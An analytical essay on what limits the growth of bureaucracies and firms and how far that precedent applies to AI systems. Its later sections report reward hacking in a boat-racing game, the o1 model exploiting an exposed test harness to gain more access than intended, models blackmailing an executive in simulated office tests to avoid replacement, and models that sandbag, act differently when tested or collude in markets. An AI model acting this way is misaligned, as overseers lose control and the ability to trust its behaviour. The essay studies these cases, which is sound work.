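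OPM's *Workforce Changes* reports a net loss of 258,108 federal employees from 20 January 2025 to September 2026, although some defence data were missing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Federal* (2026), which includes postal workers, suggests that the decline has nearly stopped. Its count was 2.685 million in June 2026 and 2.677 million in October.

Whether the federal workforce is at a record low depends partly on whether those postal workers are counted. The Washington Times (2026) included them and reported that the workforce in early 2026 was the smallest since 1966. Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* excludes them and gives 2.04 million for January 2026, the lowest in at least 15 years but well above the 1.78 million of 2000. The civilian federal workforce did reach a record low as a share of non-farm jobs,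 at 1.72 per cent in November 2025, according to calculations in Richter's (2025) *The Fed Should Look at Private-Sector Jobs Growth and Not Get Distracted*, which used data going back to 1939.

These cuts are strong evidence that a determined superior can reverse an agency's growth. They fit Niskanen's idea of a sponsor less well, because the president ordered them and Congress partly resisted. In November 2025 Congress barred formal layoffs until the end of January and cancelled those begun since 1 October. Federal courts temporarily paused some dismissals, though higher courts lifted several of those pauses.

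We can't tell from the cuts whether the agencies had been trying to expand, or whether the departed staff were doing useful work. The smaller workforce also may not last. Federal staff grew by 37 per cent in 1951, during the Korean War, after five years of cuts. Richter notes that people who lost jobs at government contractors appear in the private-sector figures, so the official count misses part of the reduction. Even a complete count would be a poor measure of power. The hiring freeze exempted immigration enforcement, so the government could gain power over immigrants while employing fewer people in total.

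### Turning down a bigger job

Sponsors matter less if agencies don't want everything they are offered. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often care more about autonomy than about size. They want a task that is clearly theirs, with few rivals and few outsiders who can interfere.

One of his examples is J. Edgar Hoover, who for decades kept the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) out of drug enforcement. Drug cases would have justified more agents and a bigger budget, but Hoover feared that dealers' money would corrupt his staff and ruin the bureau's reputation. The FBI received general authority over such cases only in 1982, ten years after his death. Leaders of the Department of Defense were similarly reluctant in the 1980s, when members of Congress wanted the armed forces to do more to intercept drug smugglers.

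If the legislature offered the bridge bureau another £3 million to inspect lorries, the official in Niskanen's original model would accept at once. The official Wilson describes might refuse, because the bureau would need a different kind of engineer, haulage companies would oppose it, and the police might claim the same work.

The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012) reports that Wilson rejected theories in which officials simply maximise budgets. He thought American agencies now faced "a fiercely competitive collection of critics" instead of loyal allies, partly because the courts had made agencies easier to challenge. Each new task can bring an agency more of these critics.

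Reason's *Getting Down to Details*, a review of Wilson's book, replies that economic theories of bureaucracy were meant to explain the general relationship between governments and bureaus, not to predict what a particular bureau will do, much as economics explains markets better than single firms. This is a fair defence of a theory about averages, but the evidence that bureaus maximise their budgets on average is itself weak, and a few clear refusals are enough to show that expansion isn't automatic. Wilson's cases can't show how common refusals are, because a refusal makes a more memorable story than an agency quietly accepting a new task.

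An agency that refuses to grow may still be protecting its power, so a preference for autonomy limits size more reliably than it limits power. Hoover's FBI was smaller than it could have been, but he had unusual freedom to run it as he liked. He resembles the official who accepts a smaller total budget to control more of it.

### Reliable, and slow to change

Organisations also stop growing because people no longer want what they are good at. In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that customers and backers favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Eastern Air Lines, for example, guaranteed every passenger on its shuttle a seat, even though keeping spare planes ready was expensive. An organisation can keep such promises only if it works much the same way every day.

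Over time, unreliable organisations fail, leaving the reliable ones. But the stable routines that make an organisation reliable also make it hard to change, a condition that Hannan and Freeman called structural inertia. In their theory, inertia results from this selection, so it can be common even if no manager is lazy or afraid of change.

They meant that an organisation is inert if it changes more slowly than its surroundings. Suppose the pump firm needs four years to design an electric pump and retrain its crews. If sales of its old pumps fall by 5 per cent a year, it has 81 per cent of them left when the new model is ready. If they fall by 30 per cent a year, it has 24 per cent left and may already have gone bankrupt. Hurrying is risky too, because one change usually forces others. A new motor needs new suppliers, test benches and repair manuals, and for a while the firm may be as unreliable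 as a new one.

Inertia limits expansion late and crudely. It does not slow a firm whose hiring rule still suits the market, and may even help the rule survive. It limits expansion only when conditions change and the firm keeps adding crews even though customers are leaving.

Tests of the theory have given mixed results. Among 142 independent American agencies, those that actively adapted were more likely to close, as Hannan and Freeman would expect. However, agencies that stayed the same were not significantly safer. Adapting may be dangerous, but agencies also adapt when they are already in trouble, and that trouble may have caused some of the extra closures.

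### Which brakes need somebody else?

Sponsors, courts, competitors and corporate raiders can restrain an organisation only if they are able and willing to act. Slow training and loss of control would limit its growth even without outside pressure. Inertia and a preference for autonomy arise inside the organisation, but the danger comes from outside, from departing customers in the case of inertia and from critics in the case of autonomy.

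Loss of control is easiest to see with numbers. Oliver Williamson, whose managers liked having staff, worked out in 1967 how it could limit a firm's size. Suppose each level of an organisation carries out a fraction $\alpha$ of what the level above intended. After an instruction has passed down $n$ levels, the share that survives is

$$\alpha^n .$$

If every manager supervises five people and $\alpha$ is 0.9, a firm with three levels below the chief executive has 125 workers at the bottom, who do 73 per cent of what she wants. With six levels it has 15,625 workers, who do 53 per cent. Eventually another level would cost more than it adds. Firms can postpone that point by splitting into divisions that need fewer instructions from the top, which may be why some have become enormous.

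Staff who disagree with an expansion can refuse to carry it out, or leave. Superiors can punish a refusal, as John Mumma's superiors did in the Forest Service. Leaving has more effect when those who leave are hard to replace, as experienced managers are.

| Restraint | Source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Outside | Strong that they can cut staff, weak on how often they will want to |
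| Courts | Outside | Weak for size: in 2025 they delayed cuts, not growth |
| Competitors | Outside | Moderate: they can drive firms out, but profit and growth are only loosely linked |
| Takeovers and lenders | Outside | Mixed: protected American companies did not expand on average |
| Wish for autonomy | Both | Clear cases, but no measure of how typical they are |
| Structural inertia | Both | Mixed |
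| Slow training of managers | Inside | Moderate: several studies agree, but the effects are small |
| Loss of control with size | Inside | Sound in theory, with a small effect in the one franchise chain |
| Staff who object or leave | Inside | Weak: mostly individual cases |

Internal limits mostly slow an organisation's growth, while outsiders can shrink it. A shortage of trained managers only delays the pump firm's next crew, but a bank that calls in its loans can halve the firm in a month. The bank has to notice a problem first, though, and it has little reason to look while the firm is paying its interest.

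## How good a precedent are organisations for AI systems?

A bank can restrain the pump firm because the firm needs the bank's money, reacts at human speed and consists of people who want to avoid ruin. An AI system might have none of these features. Writers have nevertheless compared companies with thinking machines for more than a decade, whether to warn of danger, to dismiss such warnings or to find useful tools.

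### Who makes the comparison, and why

An early version of this comparison is the essay *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, whose title refers to the moment when machines surpass their makers. The essay describes corporations as very good at getting what they need, and suggests that pursuing profit was for a long time close to, but never the same as, improving people's lives. Profit would then be a cue that used to accompany good results, as the pump firm's order book did before buyers began placing duplicate orders.

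In 2017 the science fiction writer Charlie Stross called corporations "slow AIs". According to Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017), he thought technology billionaires who fear runaway machines are projecting their fears of the businesses they nominally command. Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, argued much the same, and *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) quotes his later remark that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism.

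Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agrees that companies resemble future AIs, since he regards both as optimisation processes that can ignore what people value even when the information is available. Facebook's staff, for example, know that people enjoy seeing friends in person, but the company has little incentive to act on this. However, he argues that a new thing's resemblance to something that exists doesn't show that the new thing is impossible or safe. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but that isn't evidence that engineers will never build one. Some of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang was warning about capitalism, not saying that AI is safe.

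In *The Handover*, the political scientist David Runciman (2023) describes modern states and corporations as artificial agents that people built for their own convenience and can't be sure of controlling. He thinks they differ from ancient Rome because people can replicate them. A similar blueprint has made both Denmark and South Korea prosperous, though the two countries have little else in common. States and corporations also built the machines that may come next, so he is as interested in how the two kinds of agent will combine as in how they resemble each other. According to Kirkus Reviews, he thinks AIs are unlikely to be able to master the world without help from corporations and governments.

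Other writers find the precedent reassuring. In an online discussion, one AI safety researcher pointed to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which pursues its mandate of maximum employment and stable prices within the law, with occasional mistakes. He thought that if an AI with the same powers behaved as well, people would say that somebody had solved the problem of keeping AI to its makers' intentions. But he also expected a badly designed AI to behave much worse. The Federal Reserve shows that people can hold a powerful agent to a mandate when it consists of economists with careers, colleagues and a legal duty to testify before Congress, but an AI might not be constrained in these ways.

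Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, borrow methods from institutions rather than using their record as a precedent. They propose governing AI agents with explicit rules about who may act, what others can observe, which actions bring penalties and how to review the evidence. They aim to make compliance the agent's best option even if training gave it the wrong goals. This is similar to what Niskanen wanted for bureaus, and it depends on the agents responding to incentives.

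### What a company can't do

A superintelligence would be an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* examines whether companies meet this definition, and finds that they greatly exceed individuals mainly on work that can be divided among many people. Boeing designs far better airliners than any single engineer could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than hire a strong player and let them choose the moves. In chess, the champion Garry Kasparov beat a crowd of opponents who chose their moves together.

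A simple statistical model shows why adding people helps so little with such problems. Suppose the quality of each person's best idea follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best idea from ten people then averages about 131, from 100 people about 150, and from 1,000 people about 165. Going from 100 people to 1,000 therefore adds 900 salaries but improves the best idea by only 15 points on average. Real teams do worse, because colleagues tend to think alike and somebody has to recognise the best idea.

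A company also can't make decisions faster than its staff can think. It can do a huge amount of work in a month, but a decision that has to pass through six people takes at least as long as those six people need. This slowness gives courts, regulators and rivals time to react. According to Arbital, a superintelligence would not be limited in this way. It could improve its own methods of thinking and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, whereas a company can only hire more people, who may not communicate well with each other.

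The people inside a company have their own interests. An executive may pass up a profitable crime because she would go to prison while the shareholders kept most of the gain. Employees would object to a plan that killed them, even at a tobacco company. Arbital therefore concludes that companies pursue survival and resources only some of the time, and sometimes act as if their executives were lazy. The American factories whose managers became safe from takeover fit the description of lazy executives fairly well.

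On this evidence, the comparison with organisations can make AI seem either safer or more dangerous than it is. That people have survived corporations is no reason to expect them to survive something faster and more single-minded. But most of the features that make a superintelligence frightening in Arbital's account are only possibilities, and an AI system without them could be easier to restrain than a large company.

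### Five mechanisms

Comparing AI systems with firms is more useful when done one cause of growth at a time, because an AI system may have one of a firm's reasons for expanding but not another.

| Mechanism | In organisations | In AI systems | How good is the precedent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Markets give more weight to firms that grow | Training strengthens whatever scores well, and buyers decide which systems spread | Poor for training, better after release |
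| Copying | Slow, costly and inexact | Exact, and fast wherever there are chips to run the copy | Good, but it understates the speed |
| Spare capacity | Idle staff and machines still cost money | An idle program draws no wages | Poor for the program, good for the company that owns the chips |
| A sponsor who knows less | A legislature can't see a bureau's true costs | A user may not know what a task requires | Good where training has rewarded asking for more |
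| Stored rules | Staff can usually discuss and rewrite them | Engineers can't easily read them | Good for simple systems, uncertain for those that also plan |

AI systems surpass organisations most in how easily and exactly they can be copied. Foreign licensees of Mail Boxes Etc. followed only part of their plan, and new shop owners needed weeks of help. A copy of a trained model contains every number in the original, including those whose purpose nobody understands, much as Intel's new factory reproduced a door that led nowhere. The copy also needs no time to learn the job, so the shortage of experienced managers that slows a growing firm hardly applies.

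Exact copying also multiplies faults. If a model takes access it shouldn't in one situation out of 10,000, and 100 copies each handle 1,000 situations a day, the copies will do this about ten times a day in total. A hundred franchise owners would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out. But because the copies are identical, a developer who finds the fault in one has found it in all of them.

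Penrose's account of spare capacity does not apply well to an AI program. The pump firm looked for work for 40 idle people because it had to pay them anyway. A program that has finished its task needs no wages, and somebody can switch it off until the next morning. But the company that bought the chips is in the same position as the pump firm, because chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. Its managers therefore have a reason to find more work for AI systems, even if no system has any tendency to expand.

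The relation between a user and an AI agent can resemble the one between Niskanen's legislature and his bureau. Suppose an agent asks for 100 hours of computing and access to the whole customer database to analyse some sales figures. The user may not know that 30 hours and one table would be enough. But unlike a legislature, which cannot run the same bureau ten times, she can give ten copies of the agent budgets of between 10 and 100 hours and see which of them finish the job.

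That advantage shrinks if the copies behave differently when tested. Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which models changed their behaviour depending on whether they were being tested, and other work suggesting that capable models can deliberately underperform. They also report that AI agents in simulated markets have divided up products between them, or competed less, without being told to. Niskanen wanted rules against cartels before he would rely on competition between bureaus, and the same precaution would make sense for AI systems.

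An organisation's stored rules look like the closest match to a trained network, since such a network is amortized optimisation in the original sense. But training on varied tasks may also produce a system that searches for answers afresh, which researchers call mesa-optimisation. Pierucci and colleagues set out three reasons this could happen. A compact search method takes up less room than a stored response for every situation, it copes better with unfamiliar cases, and some tasks can't be done well without planning. If this reasoning is right, the most capable systems will be more like the pump firm's founder than its production manager.

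An AI system that combined a learned tendency to gather resources with a general ability to get around obstacles would be harder to stop than a system with only one of these. A manager who only follows the hiring rule gives up when the bank refuses to finance a fifth crew. The AI system might find another lender, without ever weighing whether more resources were worth having.

### Does training favour growth?

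Competition spreads a hiring rule because the firms that use it become bigger. Training has no such direct link. In a simple model of learning from reward, let $p_i$ be the probability that a system responds in way $i$, $R_i$ the average score that this response earns, and $\bar R$ the system's average score overall. The probability changes according to

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(R_i - \bar R) .$$

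This is the replicator equation again, with score in place of growth rate. Real training methods are more complicated, but they too strengthen responses according to score. A pump maker that doubles its workforce doubles its weight in its industry, whether or not the expansion was wise, but an agent that gathers twice as many machines during a training task gains no weight in the next round unless the machines improved its score.

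*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in one place, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing the race. This behaviour became more common only because it was rewarded, since it was useless for racing and gained the boat nothing that would help with other goals.

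Resource-gathering therefore needs a particular kind of training history. Suppose an agent that repairs software can begin each task by obtaining access to extra files. In a share $s$ of the tasks this raises its score by $b$ points, and in the rest it wastes time and costs $c$ points. If the agent can't tell the two kinds of task apart, training favours taking the access whenever

$$s > \frac{c}{b+c} .$$

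If an agent gains 10 points when access helps and loses 2 when it doesn't, the habit of taking access spreads as long as access helps in more than one task in six. The agent will then also take access in tasks where it doesn't help, unless it can tell the tasks apart, in which case it will learn to take access only when it helps.

The developer can change the result. Suppose she deducts 50 points whenever she catches the agent taking access without permission, and she catches it one time in ten. The penalty then averages 5 points per task, and the habit now spreads only if the access helps in more than seven tasks out of twelve. Training can teach an agent to hold back as readily as it teaches it to take more access, though a penalty for getting caught may also teach it to hide what it does.

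The agent that collected keys instead of opening chests fits this account. Pierucci and colleagues add that it had trained in places with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The tree-cutting agent had learned to cut as fast as possible while it was still clumsy, when cutting faster always earned more. Once it became skilled, it destroyed the forest and earned nothing for a long time, but it eventually learned to leave some trees standing. A firm whose hiring rule dates from when it was too small could go through the same sequence, if it survived long enough to change the rule.

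These two agents gathered resources because resources had been scarce or slow to collect. Pierucci and colleagues describe four other systems that learned the wrong thing in training. One ran to the end of a level and ignored the coin it was supposed to reach, one went to the corner where cheese used to be, one followed anything red, and one asked needless questions. Only the last comes close to acquiring something generally useful, namely information. Researchers designed these six examples to expose errors, so they can't show how common each error is, but they give little support to the idea that systems that learn the wrong thing normally end up seeking resources.

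### Selection after release

Once a developer puts a system on sale, the number of copies in use depends on demand, which is much closer to the market case. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* criticises developers for choosing to train models that please users with flattery and an appearance of competence. Customers who enjoy flattery will keep paying for it, and their payments help fund the next model.

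The same process could give AI systems more access to personal data. A company might sell two versions of an assistant, only one of which asks for access to the customer's email and calendar at first use. If customers who agree find the assistant more helpful and renew more often, the company might drop the other version. After a few years, assistants could read most people's email, even if neither the assistant nor anyone in the company had planned this. However, most of the power would belong to the company, which could withdraw the access if customers or courts objected.

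Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argues in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection can occur wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. AI systems vary, developers reuse the code, data and methods of successful ones, and competition between companies and armed forces determines which systems spread. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. For example, a company that checks every decision its AI makes may lose business to a competitor that doesn't.

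In Hendrycks's account, an AI system that gains influence can become more common as a result, which does not happen through training alone. But buyers and regulators also affect which systems spread, and they can favour docile ones, as breeders have done with dogs. Hendrycks proposes giving AI agents better motives, limiting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. Evidence on French and Italian manufacturers also suggests that markets are poor at selecting for a lasting trait.

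AI systems can be replaced faster than firms grow, which supports his argument. Two firms that start at equal size and grow at 5 and 2 per cent a year take 50 years to reach shares of 81 and 19 per cent. If developers replaced their systems every six months and the same gap opened with each replacement, it would take 25 years. If a company tested and replaced versions every week, it would take less than a year. All three figures assume that the advantage persists throughout, and weekly testing makes it easier for a developer both to spread an unwanted trait by accident and to remove it.

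The market precedent would apply fully only to systems that could earn money and spend it on running more copies of themselves. Selection would then favour growth itself, and a habit of acquiring computing power would spread even if it did not benefit any user.

### Does a useful thing become a habit?

Research on whether AI agents would seek power by default mostly concerns agents that plan. Tarsney uses an example with ten possible outcomes to show why power is hard to use as a predictor. One kind of power lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other kind lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving each of the rest at about 8 per cent.

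An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers the first kind, which removes the risk entirely, while the second leaves an 8 per cent risk. An agent that only cares about achieving one triumph prefers the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of success, compared with 11 per cent for the first. Organisations differ in the same way. A bank may want above all to avoid collapse, while a new drug company needs one success.

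An agent with nearly absolute power need not choose between the two kinds. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things the agent might want. Companies and government agencies have always had many rivals, so their record is a fair guide to AI systems that remain one power among many, but a poor one to a system with a real chance of escaping all its rivals.

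Thorstad examines a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In their model, an agent moves between states, each of which it values to some degree. Shutdown is a single state with nothing after it, while an agent that stays in operation can still reach many states. Of all the ways to shuffle the values among the states, most favour staying in operation.

But Thorstad objects that training doesn't shuffle values. A man who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her could have had the opposite preference, but his upbringing made that very unlikely. The number of crimes he might have committed does not make him more likely to be a criminal. Thorstad also imagines adding a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where an agent can count sheep but can never leave. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go there and stay. If that is true,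 developers have an easy way to keep agents harmless, and if it is false, counting options is a bad way to predict behaviour.

This criticism applies much less to the argument from learned habit, which doesn't assume that goals are drawn at random. But it does mean that predictions have to start from what training rewarded. Thorstad thinks broad training makes gross errors less likely, and he tested this on GPT-4o, an older language model. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the problem, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do if it had the means. The same is true when senior officials say they don't want a larger budget.

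### What AI agents have done

In an October 2023 review, Hadshar found no public example of an AI system that sought power in pursuit of goals its makers had not intended. Several of the six researchers interviewed for the review said experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern. However, larger language models, and those with more training on human ratings, more often produced text expressing a wish to gain power and avoid shutdown. Later tests have also examined models' actions.

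OpenAI described a case in 2024, in the safety report for its o1 model. The model had to break into a practice computer and read a secret file, but a fault had kept that computer from starting. The model scanned the network and found that somebody had left the software that ran the whole test open to it. It used this software to look for the fault, then to start a new copy of the practice computer with a command that printed the file. OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless and similar to ordinary technical troubleshooting, but noted that the model had gained more access than intended and used it to reach its goal.

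The model followed a plan in this case, in the sense that each step was a response to the failure of the previous one. The plan was to finish the task, and nothing in the report suggests that the model sought the access for later use. Training may still have given it the habit of looking for another way in, because a model that learns by solving such puzzles is rewarded for persistence.

Tests of simulated office work give clearer evidence of deliberate misconduct. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose the affair. Pierucci and colleagues report that models in such tests chose blackmail and deception while acknowledging that this broke the rules, and that some took actions that would have led to a person's death. The models had weighed their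 options in writing, which looks like direct optimisation. However, they were protecting their existing position rather than expanding it, and the researchers had designed the tests to leave them few good alternatives.

A model's written reasoning can mislead, as a company's plan can when somebody writes it after the decision. The model may be justifying something that training had already made likely. Researchers could use the night-work test to check this, either by telling an agent before it starts that extra access will lower its score or by giving it tasks for which the access is plainly useless. An agent that plans should leave the access alone, while one acting from habit should still take it. The keys experiment used this design, but on a very simple program.

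Neither the o1 case nor the office simulations include a record of how often gaining access was rewarded in training, so they can't show whether the agents acted from a stored habit. They also don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. An agent that obtains access to finish one job differs from an organisation that keeps what it has gained and builds on it. To establish the closer parallel, researchers would have to follow agents over many tasks and check whether they keep accumulating resources they no longer need.

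### What if institutions stop needing people?

AI could also make existing organisations more dangerous without any AI system seeking power, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and both need staff who will carry out orders. People also have explicit means of control, such as votes, but these are stronger when an institution would suffer without people's cooperation.

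If AI replaces workers, a government's dependence on its people weakens a little with each replacement. Suppose a government raises £70 of every £100 of revenue from people's wages and spending. If it neglects schools and hospitals until people's incomes fall by a tenth, it loses £7. If most of its revenue comes from taxing automated companies and people provide only £10, the same neglect costs it £1. The government could then let schools decline without becoming any more callous, because the decline would barely reduce its revenue.

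These effects could reinforce each other across institutions. Companies that no longer need many workers have more to spend on influencing governments, which have less reason to resist if they no longer need many taxpayers. Each step could look sensible to the managers who take it. The pump firm's owner replaces a crew because machines are cheaper, without thinking that she is also removing 50 people who might have refused an improper order. Runciman similarly writes that states and corporations have never entirely escaped their human make-up, and that thinking machines may change this.

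One reply is that institutions' dependence on people never made them serve people very well. Economies have been run for growth, without regard to who benefits, and people gained anyway because growth and their interests mostly coincided. On this view, AI would speed up an existing divergence between institutions' aims and people's interests, and it would be better to correct those aims.

Another criticism is that the last stage requires AI systems to be misaligned in the ordinary way. If the systems that fill the posts cared about people, they could object to harmful orders as human officials sometimes do. Aligning the systems would then largely solve the social problem too. If the systems were instead powerful and hostile, keeping a few people in the decision process would do little good.

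That criticism is strong if alignment means concern for everyone affected, but weaker if alignment means doing what the employer wants, which is what employers will pay for. An AI inspector that faithfully follows the head of the bridge bureau gives her more control than any human staff would, because it doesn't leak information, resign or lose part of each instruction as orders are passed down. The public would benefit only to the extent that she did her job well.

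How much restraint would be lost by replacing an organisation's human staff with AI depends on how much they provide now, and the evidence on that is thin. Some cases suggest the restraint is weak. John Mumma resisted higher timber targets in the Forest Service and lost his post, and Hoover's agents worked for decades under a director whom few outsiders could check. But a government that wants to do something widely hated has to find thousands of people willing to do it, and the orders it never gives for that reason do not appear in any record. Researchers could learn more by comparing offices that have replaced most of their staff with software to similar offices that have not, and counting how often somebody questions a decision before it takes effect.
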